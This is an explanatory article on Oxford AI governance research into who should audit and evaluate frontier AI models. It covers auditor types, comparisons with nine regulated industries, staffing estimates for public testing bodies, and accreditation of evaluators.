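# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on third-party assessment and audit of frontier AI

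## Who the Oxford researchers are and what they mean by an audit

In a third-party assessment of frontier AI, someone outside an AI company examines the company or its models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test these models before release and draw their own conclusions about the risks. Outsiders can use the finished product, but they rarely see the model's internals, its training data or the conditions under which the company tested it. A company's claim that its model is safe could be checked by its own staff, a firm it hires, a government agency, or a specialist the government appoints.

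Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a group at the University of Oxford, have studied third-party assessment and audit of frontier AI since 2023. Their main proposal, published in 2024, is that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, while private auditors under public oversight do much of the rest. According to the group's overview of the field, *Frontier AI Governance*, the risks of these models are unusually hard to assess because their capabilities often have no precedent.

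### The group and its papers

Robert Trager and Michael Osborne lead AIGI. Trager is a social scientist who works on international relations and the regulation of frontier AI, and Osborne specialises in machine learning. Trager also holds posts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Merlin Stein, the first author of the 2024 paper, was a doctoral candidate at the Blavatnik School. Ben Bucknall, who writes about access to models, is a doctoral student in engineering science and an AIGI affiliate. He has also been a technical adviser to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

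That institute is an AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it has been building its testing team since November 2023, and it dropped the name "AI Safety Institute" in February 2025. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* lists affiliates in senior roles at the institute and at the EU AI Office among AIGI's achievements. These ties give the group practical knowledge of how governments test models, but some people close to the group therefore work for the kind of public body whose staff and powers its papers propose expanding.

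The earliest of the papers, Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), is about the access outsiders need. They surveyed published safety research to see which forms of access it had relied on, then interviewed AI researchers about the access that mattered most to them. Limited access had led some researchers to drop projects. Others could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because they knew too little about how the developer had built and trained the model. Querying a model was enough for many evaluations at the time, but might not be for similar evaluations of later models. Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs", interfaces through which trusted researchers could fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) and keep using one version after a newer one came out. Bucknall did this work as a fellow at GovAI, and AIGI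 also lists the paper among its publications.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi, Theresa Kriecherbauer, Amin Oueslati and Trager compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and derived a procedure for deciding who should audit what in AI. Four of the five listed the University of Oxford as their affiliation, and Oueslati listed the Hertie School. None listed AIGI, although the Oxford Martin School includes the paper among its publications. A version from August 2025 is retitled *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations – AISIs?*, and its abstract replaces "auditing" with "evaluation" in many places.

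Two more papers followed in January 2025. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) considered four ways to handle one part of the problem, writing the tests: an AISI writes the test itself, writes it jointly with contracted experts, pays a third party to write it, or leaves it to the AI company. AIGI published this memo, which grew out of a workshop, but it does not reliably show what the group as a whole believes, because its fifteen authors include staff of the UK institute and of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, and Thurnherr and colleagues state that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

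The other January paper, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), looks at what companies can do together without being legally required to. It draws eight lessons from industry consortia, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, and bases on them five recommendations for AI consortia and two for national regulators. Such voluntary schemes use the companies' own expertise but do not by themselves involve an independent assessor.

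Later in 2025, Bucknall and Trager returned to the subject of access in a paper with Osborne, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They argued that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. All three list AIGI as an affiliation, and two of them direct it. Of the five papers, this one probably comes closest to representing the views of the group's leadership, though it is still a position paper by three individuals.

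Two larger works from 2026 need more careful attribution. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to examine leading AI companies. The corresponding author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the project. Trager, Ben Harack and Patricia Paskov are listed under AIGI among more than forty authors, and Bucknall is listed under the University of Oxford. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer. This matters here because the plan's focus on private auditors differs from the emphasis of the 2024 paper.

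AIGI itself published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Marta Ziosi leads the group's work on best practices, and Trager is the last author. The paper covers more than auditing. Ziosi and colleagues review each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and record the unresolved problems. Third-party evaluators are one of several groups that might work on these problems. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions, and they too include a note that individual authors need not endorse the whole paper.

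### The parts of an audit

Stein and colleagues use "audit" very broadly to include evaluations, inspections, scrutiny and monitoring, whether the work is exploratory testing or a check against a fixed rule. An evaluation is narrower. It tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. An audit may involve one evaluation, many, or none, as when an auditor reads a company's emergency plans.

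Brundage and colleagues define an audit more strictly. A third party must rigorously verify the developer's safety and security claims and measure its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. A company's review of its own model would not qualify, nor would an outsider's test of a public chatbot. Stein and colleagues count both as audits, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much auditing already happens.

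The 2024 paper divides every audit into three steps:

1. Somebody develops the method and the rules.
2. Somebody collects evidence by that method.
3. Somebody judges the evidence and writes a report.

The division is useful mainly because different people can do the three parts. A government can write the rules for an audit and leave the fieldwork to a private firm, or let a company gather evidence that an official then judges. For brevity, Stein and colleagues left out what happens after the report, such as publication or a penalty.

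They also separate audits by what they examine. A governance audit covers how the company runs itself, mostly through documents: how it identifies risks, who is responsible for what, how it handles data, and what it would do in an emergency. A security audit tests whether an intruder could get at the company's software and data, by hacking or by walking into the building. The third kind examines the model itself. Its methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the model misbehave, and studies of how a model affects its users and society. The scheme does not cover audits of finished products built on a model.

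Model tests differ in how much the assessor can see. With black-box access, the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, much as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access reveals some of the internals, such as the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. White-box access reveals all of them, including the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. More access allows stronger tests. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that an assessor can use a model's internals to automate the search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, which is possible but less efficient from outside. Governance and security audits depend on evidence outside the model, in usage records or on the company's premises.

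The three levels are a simplification. Bucknall and Trager had earlier distinguished five kinds of access: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining background material such as training data. A researcher who fine-tunes a model through an interface changes it without necessarily seeing its internals, so fine-tuning access has no obvious place on a scale based on how much the assessor can see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues observed that the field still had no common framework for describing evaluators' access, and proposed another taxonomy. They also pointed out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what that means in practice.

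Stein and colleagues illustrate the steps with a benchmark test, which is the simplest case. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has worrying knowledge of biological weapons. The auditor first has to choose or build a set of benchmarks and turn it into a software package. This is partly conceptual work, because the score has to measure what the audit is about. A model might do well on textbook biology and still be useless in a laboratory. The work may take experts on the model, on testing and on pathogens. They may not need the model itself at this stage, since similar samples may be enough.

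Next, the auditor puts the questions to the model and records the answers. This requires only black-box access, but it can take substantial engineering. Someone has to format the data and make the testing software work with the developer's system, and a mistake in either step could produce a low score that reflects the set-up rather than the model.

The test run gives the auditor a score, such as 70% correct, but the auditor can't tell from the score alone whether the model is dangerous. In the last step, the auditor interprets the score, decides whether to order further tests and what the company should fix, and then writes the report. At this stage the auditor may work from reports of the test and ask for more access if something looks wrong.

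Thurnherr and colleagues note that, for harder tests, an assessor may need to know in detail how the test was developed to interpret its results. Some methods also involve repeatedly trying to elicit a hidden ability from a particular model. Whoever develops such a test needs about as much access to the model as whoever runs it, so it is difficult to split the two jobs between organisations.

### Four types of auditor

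Stein and colleagues sort possible auditors into four types. A public body is a government institution, such as an AI safety institute (AISI), that audits, sets the rules or oversees other auditors. A publicly appointed auditor is a private firm, university or civil-society group that a public body has chosen. An auditee-selected auditor is an outsider that the audited company chooses or pays. Internal auditors work for the company itself, an arrangement that was close to the norm in advanced AI in 2024.

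The paper rates each type on independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. The ratings come from the auditing literature and the authors' own assumptions.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | The company neither chooses nor pays it | Slow to expand | Can build expertise if the public cares about the risk; may lack rare skills | Can insist on seeing evidence, including sensitive material |
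| Publicly appointed | Has to satisfy the public body to be chosen again | Appointment procedures cause delay | Wide choice of specialists | Less than a public body; may need security clearance |
| Auditee-selected | Has a reason to be lenient, to win repeat business | Can grow quickly with demand | Wide choice of specialists | Less than a public body; may need security clearance |
| Internal | Shares the company's pressure to cut costs and release products | Directly available, but varies with the company's size | Knows the product best; may not understand its effects on outsiders | Usually the best, unless managers restrict it |

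No type of auditor is best on every measure. Internal auditors have the most knowledge and access but are the least independent. A public body is more independent and has the authority to demand evidence, but it may have too few people able to interpret it. In the table, the two kinds of private external auditor differ almost only in who chooses them, and that explains most of the difference in their independence.

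Stein and colleagues call these types "idealized", and real auditors can differ from them considerably. The high rating for independence describes what a publicly appointed auditor could be. In practice, they write, many such auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting services. Officials can come under political pressure or hope for a job at the company they are auditing. An internal auditor who answers to the company's board has more freedom than one who answers to its managers. Resources also vary within a type. The paper compares Google, which had close to 200,000 employees at the time, with OpenAI, which had fewer than 3,000.

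The table has no row for academics and civil-society groups that examine AI models on their own initiative. Stein and colleagues were mainly interested in audits that the law requires, and suggest that such groups could be included in the publicly appointed type without much effect on the results. That seems right for a university team with a government mandate, but less so for a team that nobody has appointed, because it cannot force a company to give it access, though it may be as independent as any public body.

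## What nine regulated industries show about who audits

AI auditing was too new in 2024 to have mature models to compare, so Stein and colleagues studied other industries. They began with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept those where companies file many patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of their nine cases are American: the annual reports of listed companies, credit ratings of securities, radio-frequency devices, civil aircraft, medical software, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms. They focused on the United States because it leads in AI development. They also briefly compared American rules with those in the EU and the UK and found no major differences, though the American rules were slightly looser in most industries.

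For each case, the researchers worked out who writes the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. To find the bodies involved, they asked Google and ChatGPT the same question, kept the names that both returned, and looked up each body's role on its website, in federal law or in the press. They then looked for features of the industry that might explain the division of labour. This approach comes from hybrid governance theory, a branch of institutional economics. According to this theory, oversight works when the overseer suits the conditions of the job, such as how uncertain the matter is and how costly it is to check.

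Other researchers have drawn lessons for AI from the same industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, places the paper in a fairly new group of studies on domestic safety rules, and suggests that the founding of AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Act created demand for such studies. RAND, an American research organisation, compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, to find lessons for protecting AI companies from intruders.

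### Seven factors and how the study measured them

Stein and colleagues settled on seven factors. They could not measure most of them directly, so they used a stand-in for each.

| Factor | What it is meant to capture | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | How hard the risks are to predict and measure | Length of the relevant ISO (international technical) standards, and the share still in draft |
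| Possible harm to outsiders | How likely and how severe an accident would be for society | Entry for a related event in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Verification cost | How much work it takes to check a company's claims | How invasive the tests are, from desk checks to trials in real use |
| Information sensitivity | How much damage a leak of audit material could do | Strictest government secrecy rules that apply |
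| Market concentration | How far a few companies dominate | Herfindahl index |
| Rarity of skills | How hard it is to find qualified auditors | Typical salary in a comparable private job |
| Public concern | How much the public cares about the industry's risks | Google News results, 2019–2024 |

Criticality, the paper's central concept, combines risk uncertainty, possible harm, verification cost and information sensitivity.

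The study sorts each measurement into low, medium or high. It rates skills by salary, with anything above $150,000 counted as high and anything below $110,000 as low, so an aircraft engineer's skills are rated medium. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. It is close to zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly, and the study treats anything above 1,000 as high. For AI, the study assumes two companies with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875.

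Some of the proxies are better than others. Economists routinely use the Herfindahl index, and salaries are a reasonable clue to scarcity. The length of ISO standards is a more questionable choice. Stein and colleagues reason that riskier industries need more standards, and that where there is more risk, more of it probably remains undetected. But long standards can also mean that engineers understand a risk well, and Stein and colleagues later treat standardised testing as a reason to worry less about who does the audit.

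### The scores and the pattern

To compare industries, the study scores low, medium and high ratings as 1, 2 and 3 and averages them. Civil aircraft rate high on three of the seven factors. Their auditors inspect sites and test aircraft in real use, export controls restrict the information, and a few companies dominate. The other four ratings are medium, so the average is (3 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 7 = 2.43.

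The authors also ranked the industries by how much of the auditing a public body does. Regulators take part in all three steps in the top four industries and in two steps for defence contractors. In the other four, they mainly set the standards.

| Regime | Average score | Rank by public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (cybersecurity) | 2.66 | 1 |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 |
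| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | 4 |
| Defence contractors (cybersecurity) | 1.86 | 5 |
| Power grids (cybersecurity) | 1.86 | 6 |
| Securities ratings | 1.50 | 9 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 8 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 7 |

Public bodies generally do more of the auditing in industries where criticality and market concentration are high. Stein and colleagues regard criticality as the more important factor.

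Nuclear cybersecurity and radio devices are at opposite ends of the scale from public to private auditing. A nuclear accident could be catastrophic, the audit material is restricted, and there are few operators to inspect, so the public body judges the evidence itself and shares the job of collecting it with the plant's staff. Radio devices are numerous and varied, a faulty one does comparatively little harm, and an auditor can check one without extensive trials. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on these devices, and the public body checks the auditors because it would struggle to examine every device itself.

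### The three-step logic

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for deciding who should audit:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body has appointed. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. If there are many audits to do and they require no sensitive information, private auditors can do them.
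3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match those two answers.

Safety comes before efficiency in this procedure. Nuclear plants are safety-critical, so their auditors need to be independent, which favours a public body. A public body expands slowly, but that matters less when there are few plants, and public concern helps it get funding for specialist staff. For radio devices, independence matters less and the volume of work favours private firms.

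Choosing who should audit is harder when audits are both critical and numerous. A public body would be independent enough but might not be able to do them all. Appointed auditors are the natural compromise, since the state still chooses them but can draw on a larger pool of people.

Whether frontier AI falls into that group depends on how many audits there will be, which Stein and colleagues consider very uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five companies and observes that, at this scale, government-run assessment could be more independent and faster than building a private market from scratch. This contradicts the usual assumption that private assessment is more efficient. But each company can release several models a year, and each model may need many tests, so the number of companies understates the work.

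### How far the comparison supports the logic

Stein and colleagues describe how nine industries divide the work of auditing. They acknowledge that they did not measure which regimes catch dangerous products or prevent accidents. They find that regulators do more in critical industries and conclude that they should. This conclusion assumes that matching the auditor to the conditions makes oversight effective, which comes from the theory and is not tested by the nine cases.

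The pattern may also have historical causes. Brundage and colleagues recount that American drug makers did not need approval to sell a medicine until after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people, and that thalidomide led to further requirements two decades later. In aviation, industry leaders campaigned for the first federal rules in 1926 because they thought flying would not succeed commercially without safety standards. Much stricter standards followed a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. If disasters produce strong regulators, they could also produce some of the public concern that the study counts as a separate factor. Stein and colleagues accept that politics and history shaped these regimes. This matters for AI because a dangerous industry might not get a strong public auditor until something goes badly wrong, even if one would suit it well.

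The measurements are rough too. The cut-offs are, in the paper's words, "somewhat arbitrary", and the ratings do not always follow them. Defence contractors have a Herfindahl index of 176 but are rated highly concentrated, while radio devices have an index of 557 but are rated low. Under the paper's thresholds, contractors should be low and radio devices medium. Correcting both ratings would give the two regimes the same score, 1.57, although regulators are much more involved with contractors. The appendix averages six ratings to give nuclear cybersecurity a score of 2.66, but the main text lists seven, which average 2.57.

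Two of the stand-ins also produced odd readings. A news search for cybersecurity at nuclear plants returned 43 million results, while one for cybersecurity in the power grid returned 50,000. The gap probably reflects how the search engine handled the wording, since actual coverage surely did not differ by a factor of 860. In the risk register, the events chosen for medical software and online platforms have the same impact level and probability range, yet the study rates possible harm as high for one and low for the other.

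At least one apparent error obscures part of the pattern. The appendix rates information about radio devices as highly sensitive, but the reason it gives concerns aircraft electronics and was apparently copied from the aviation entry. The main text calls the same information less sensitive. A lower rating would move radio devices further from the nuclear case, as the theory predicts. Nuclear plants and aircraft stay at the top of the list after all these corrections, but the order in the middle becomes unreliable, and with only nine cases there is little other evidence.

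Stein and colleagues score frontier AI between 1.7 and 2.86 on the scale. The low end is just above securities ratings, where the regulator mostly sets standards, and the high end is above nuclear plants. Half of the range comes from possible harm and information sensitivity, each of which could be low or high. In 2024 the British risk register had no entry for advanced AI, and few rules restricted the sharing of audit material, though they expected both to change. Anyone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will therefore place it beside nuclear power and conclude that governments should test it, while a sceptic can use the same table to argue for private auditors. Stein and colleagues make their recommendation conditional on policymakers sharing their view of the risk.

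The seven factors only partly capture another difference between AI and the other industries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws its own analogies with aviation and clinical research but calls them imperfect, because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure. An aircraft inspector has an airworthiness standard to check against, while an AI auditor often has to decide what a dangerous result would look like before running the test. This seems to favour auditors with research skills, whether public or private, over those who are good at applying a fixed procedure.

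### The Boeing 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues offer aviation as one of two rough models for the most critical AI tests. Advocates of outside oversight often cite it in stronger terms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, states that aviation "rejects manufacturer self-attestation" and requires independent certification. The 737 MAX shows that certification can be much less independent in practice.

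Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design but delegated much of the work to Boeing, whose own employees checked the company's compliance on the regulator's behalf.

Delegation of this kind is routine in aviation. The appendix of the 2024 paper lists the oversight of "delegated organisations" among the FAA's tasks. A regulator can therefore rank high for public involvement because it takes part in writing the rules, collecting the evidence and judging it, even though the manufacturer does much of the checking. The ranking shows who takes part in each step, but little about how closely the public body examines the evidence or whether its staff could spot a mistake in the company's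 analysis.

The delegation also exposes a weakness in the three-step logic. Aircraft certification is critical, so the first step calls for an independent auditor. The second step considers who has the skills and access, and for a new aircraft that is often the manufacturer. Delegating work for efficiency can then gradually undo the choice of an independent auditor, which was made for safety. Stein and colleagues describe a gradual transfer of work as normal. In aviation, health care and several other industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over work that the public bodies had done themselves. Stein and colleagues present this as progress, and for familiar products it may be. But the MAX was an update of a familiar aircraft with important new software, and a new version of an AI model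 could present the same problem.

The crashes may show that there was too little public auditing, since Boeing employees were doing work that the public believed the government did. This is at least as plausible as the conclusion that public auditing failed. If so, the case supports Stein and colleagues' preference for public auditors, provided that the public body keeps enough expertise to question what it is told.

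American lawmakers responded by tightening certification. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the new legal requirements considerably prolonged the approval of the smallest MAX, which the FAA certified only in August 2026. The largest version followed in October, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

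Even so, the FAA continues to delegate. In July 2026, as Walsh reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026), the agency again let Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for its own new 737 MAX and 787 jets. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly. That is a narrower and more repetitive job than approving a new design, so by the logic of the 2024 paper it is a better candidate for delegation. The FAA still restored Boeing's authority only after an eight-month review of the company's production and quality systems.

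### Safety schemes run by the industry

Companies can also check one another, which does not fit neatly into any of the four types of auditor. The reviewer comes from outside the firm under review but shares many of its interests.

Simpson and colleagues studied voluntary schemes in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They argue that industry consortia were key to making both industries safer, and that similar schemes could reduce the risks of AI without burdening companies excessively. They had in mind the Frontier Model Forum, founded by leading AI companies, and a consortium attached to the US government's AI safety institute. Both aviation and nuclear power also had strong regulators, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the voluntary schemes. In European aviation, for instance, companies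 share reports of safety incidents partly because the law requires reporting.

American nuclear power has probably the best-known example of peer review. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants with the help of engineers from other members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judges it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but a poor inspection can now also raise the premium a plant pays to the industry's mutual insurer. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at any plant would have damaged public trust in all of them.

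Peer reviewers can offer three things a government inspector may lack: knowledge of how a well-run plant operates, lessons from what worked elsewhere, and pressure on a company to do better than the law requires. Peer review can therefore replace some of the technical advice and routine inspection that a regulator would otherwise provide.

Peer review cannot replace the regulator's legal power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes federal regulators as an important check on the nuclear industry, and INPO's peer pressure probably works better because plant managers know that a government agency could step in. Peer review is also a poor safeguard against a standard that suits every company but is too low for the public, because reviewers who work under that standard themselves have little reason to object to it.

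AI companies, like nuclear power companies, have a reason to care about one another's safety, because a disaster at one could turn the public against the whole industry. But conditions for peer review are less favourable in AI. American nuclear plants had little need to hide their methods from one another, whereas AI companies compete fiercely and guard their models closely. The engineers best qualified to examine a model may work for rivals, whom its developer would be least willing to let in. Sharing information about incidents requires much less trust, and the Frontier Model Forum has started there. Its issue brief on information sharing and incident reporting looks to aviation and nuclear energy for lessons and describes the AI industry's own mechanisms as still at an early stage.

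## Dividing the work between public bodies and accredited assessors

AI companies are unlikely to let rivals study their models closely, so a thorough outside examination has to come from a government or a private auditor. Stein and colleagues applied their three-step logic to each type of AI audit to decide which of the two should conduct it.

### Which audits go to whom

| Audit | Who should do it | Why |
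|---|---|---|
| Grey-box and white-box model tests for critical risks | Public body or its appointees | Sensitive findings, no standard method, costly to verify |
| Governance audits | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have mature methods; findings are mostly harmless if they leak |
| Security audits | Mostly private auditors under public oversight | Mature methods, but some findings are sensitive |
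| Black-box benchmarks | Private auditors under public oversight | Standard and largely automatic; competition may improve the tests |

A test belongs in the first row if it concerns a critical risk, such as a threat to national security, and requires both deep access to the model and sensitive information. For example, an assessor might try to extract instructions for a biological weapon from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A leaked report of a successful attempt could help someone repeat it. (The paper's heading for this recommendation mentions "Gray- and Black-Box" tests, but the text and abstract refer to grey-box and white-box tests.)

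Stein and colleagues suggest that a team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the AI company could do this work. The company's staff know the model best, so including them would ease the shortage of expertise. But it would bring back some of the conflict of interest that public testing is supposed to avoid, unless only the officials and appointed experts judged the results.

Security audits are harder to assign than the table suggests. Stein and colleagues make an exception for "certain kinds" that involve dangerous information, but do not specify which. They rated the information as highly sensitive in all three cybersecurity regimes they studied. A list of weaknesses in an AI company's defences would help anyone trying to steal a model, so the exception may cover much of security auditing.

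The level of access is also an imperfect guide to how critical a test is. A pathogen expert who spends a month questioning a model through an ordinary chat window has only black-box access, but could still discover something very dangerous. Such a test is neither a routine benchmark nor a white-box test, and it is unclear from the recommendations who should run it. Since the three-step logic puts safety before efficiency, the public body or its appointees should probably do so.

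### How many staff a public body would need

To estimate the staff required, Stein and colleagues counted the people who do audit work at American regulators and divided by the revenue of the industry concerned. They then multiplied the result by the revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. For civil aircraft, they counted 1,822 staff and about $63 billion of revenue:

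1,822 / 63 ≈ 29 staff per billion dollars

29 × 25 ≈ 720 staff for AI

Medical device oversight has 1,207 staff for an industry with about $185 billion in revenue, or 6.5 staff per billion. Applying the same ratio to AI gives about 160 staff. Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains a critical and concentrated industry.

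The staff counts involve a lot of guesswork. Where a regulator's documents did not show how many people worked on audits, the researchers usually divided a department's staff evenly among its tasks. For example, they assigned a third of the 5,140 people in one FAA division to certification, inspection and enforcement, then subtracted a fifth of that group for enforcement. This left 1,370 people, and a similar calculation for another division gave the remaining 452.

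The nuclear figures are also inconsistent. The appendix lists 36 staff and $0.36 billion of revenue, which is 100 staff per billion, but gives the ratio as 66.67. The printed ratio implies about 1,670 staff for AI, and the corrected one implies 2,500. Even the corrected estimate is of little use, because it applies a ratio based on the market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants to the $25 billion revenue of the whole generative AI industry. This mismatch is why the nuclear comparison gives the largest estimate in the study despite being based on only 36 staff.

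For company accounts, the study's count of the people who oversee auditors is probably too low. It includes only two officials at the US securities regulator, who deal with the board appointments and budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It leaves out the staff of the PCAOB itself, a non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Overseeing private auditors therefore takes more people than the "<30" in the paper's summary suggests.

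This method's staffing estimate rises in proportion to AI revenue, which has grown since 2024. An AI industry with $100 billion of revenue would need about 650 staff at the medical-device ratio or 2,900 at the aviation ratio, the latter well above the number the study counted at the FAA.

Stein and colleagues call the method "simplistic" and warn that the size of the industry does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs. A company could double its revenue by finding more customers for the same model, which would not double the number of models to test. A developer could also keep a dangerous model for internal use and earn almost nothing from it. Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise releasing products.

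The study also includes an estimate based on the work itself. Stein and colleagues sent a worksheet to AI auditing experts and received eleven responses: three from people at AI companies, three from regulators' testing teams, two from academics and three from non-profit auditors. The worksheet asked how many people would be needed, and for how long, to audit one model or a significant update. These are some of the estimates for one to three years ahead, assuming that AI proves highly critical:

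| Task | Staff and time per model |
|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 people for a week |
| Collecting evidence on risk management | 1–2 people for 1–4 weeks |
| Cybersecurity tests | 2–5 people for a month |
| Adversarial tests by outside experts | 10–100 people for a month |
| White-box tests for hidden abilities | 10–100 people for a month |
| Studies of how people interact with the model | 10–100 people for a month |
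| Studies of effects on society | 10–100 people for a month |
| Judging the evidence from model tests | 3–20 people for a month |

The four largest tasks add up to between 40 and 400 months of work per model. A public body that did all four for ten models a year would need roughly 33 to 330 full-time staff. The experts gave 80% confidence intervals, so adding up the extremes exaggerates the range, but the uncertainty is still very large. Estimating staff from tasks is still more useful than scaling by revenue because it depends on the number of models and tests. It also shows why private auditors could take over benchmarks without much reducing the public body's workload.

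Stein and colleagues estimate that 70–90% of auditing staff at the regulators for aircraft and medical devices are technical specialists. They expect a body that mainly oversees private auditors to need more generalists. The evidence for this is mixed, since they give the same technical share for company accounts and power grids, where private auditors do more. For AI, they recommend a mixed team of engineers, compliance specialists and experts on particular dangers. They also suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance, so that the public body can expand quickly when several models arrive at once.

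### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr and colleagues see a different weakness in each of their four approaches to developing evaluations:

- An AISI that writes the test itself can use classified information and keep the test secure, but the work is expensive and does not help other developers of tests to grow.
- Writing it jointly with contracted experts adds specialist knowledge and makes oversight easier, but takes time to coordinate.
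- Grants to third parties allow more experiments and let several groups replicate a result, but the public body has less control over quality.
- AI companies have the expertise and can write tests cheaply, but they benefit from tests that make their models look safe.

The choice depends partly on the risk and partly on the test method. For the risk, Thurnherr and colleagues ask what expertise the test requires, whether it involves classified information, how urgent it is, and how important it is to prevent the harm. For the method, they consider the model access and technical skills required, the cost, and how easily an outsider could verify that the test works. Test developers need more access if the company plans to release the model's weights, because people who misuse such a model can fine-tune it and the test developers need to be able to do the same.

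They apply these criteria in two steps:

1. Find out who is capable of developing the evaluation, given the necessary skills, access, money and security clearances.
2. Choose the most suitable of those candidates, considering speed, efficiency and independence. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, ask whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how soon.

The main example is a test of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon by providing information that is already public. A suitable method is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a relevant task, typically by comparing the performance of participants who use the model with that of participants who do not.

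Many organisations could pass the first step. The study requires biological expertise, but no classified information and little technical skill in AI. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that it would be fairly cheap to develop, and the assessor needs extensive access to the model only if the company will release the weights. The second step therefore matters more. A government in a hurry might choose whoever can finish first, while one that is very worried about biological weapons might put more weight on independence. The memo's appendix recommends funding several third parties, because a model could help with such weapons in many uncertain ways and few people know how to test for them. Governments might also require AI companies to develop tests that outsiders can verify.

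By contrast, the memo recommends that an AISI develop in-house the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this test requires near-white-box access and possibly classified information. The two tests concern the same danger, which suggests that governments should allocate work test by test rather than assign a whole subject to one organisation.

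The assumption that an uplift study is cheap applies only to developing it. Going by the 2024 survey, running one could be expensive, so an organisation that can afford to write a good protocol may not be able to afford to carry it out.

Thurnherr and colleagues also want governments to help create a market for evaluations, partly so that testing continues if an AISI loses its budget. Governments could publish testing software, as the UK institute did with its tool Inspect, and give researchers grants and computing power. They could also issue guidance on which tests are likely to become mandatory, so that private firms know what to invest in. Another option is for governments to temporarily take on some of the evaluators' legal liability. Companies might have to report the evaluations they develop and register some internal ones in advance, which would make it harder to hide unfavourable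 results. Thurnherr and colleagues expect direct support to be needed for the next two to four years, after which governments could concentrate on oversight.

### What accreditation would check

Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and meets set standards. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body could review an evaluator's internal governance and ask for proof that the evaluator follows certain standards. They want accreditation to be an endorsement, not a licence. AI companies and governments could use it to identify reliable evaluators, while organisations without accreditation could continue to develop tests. In a field with few experts, a compulsory licence could exclude small research groups that have useful methods but no compliance staff.

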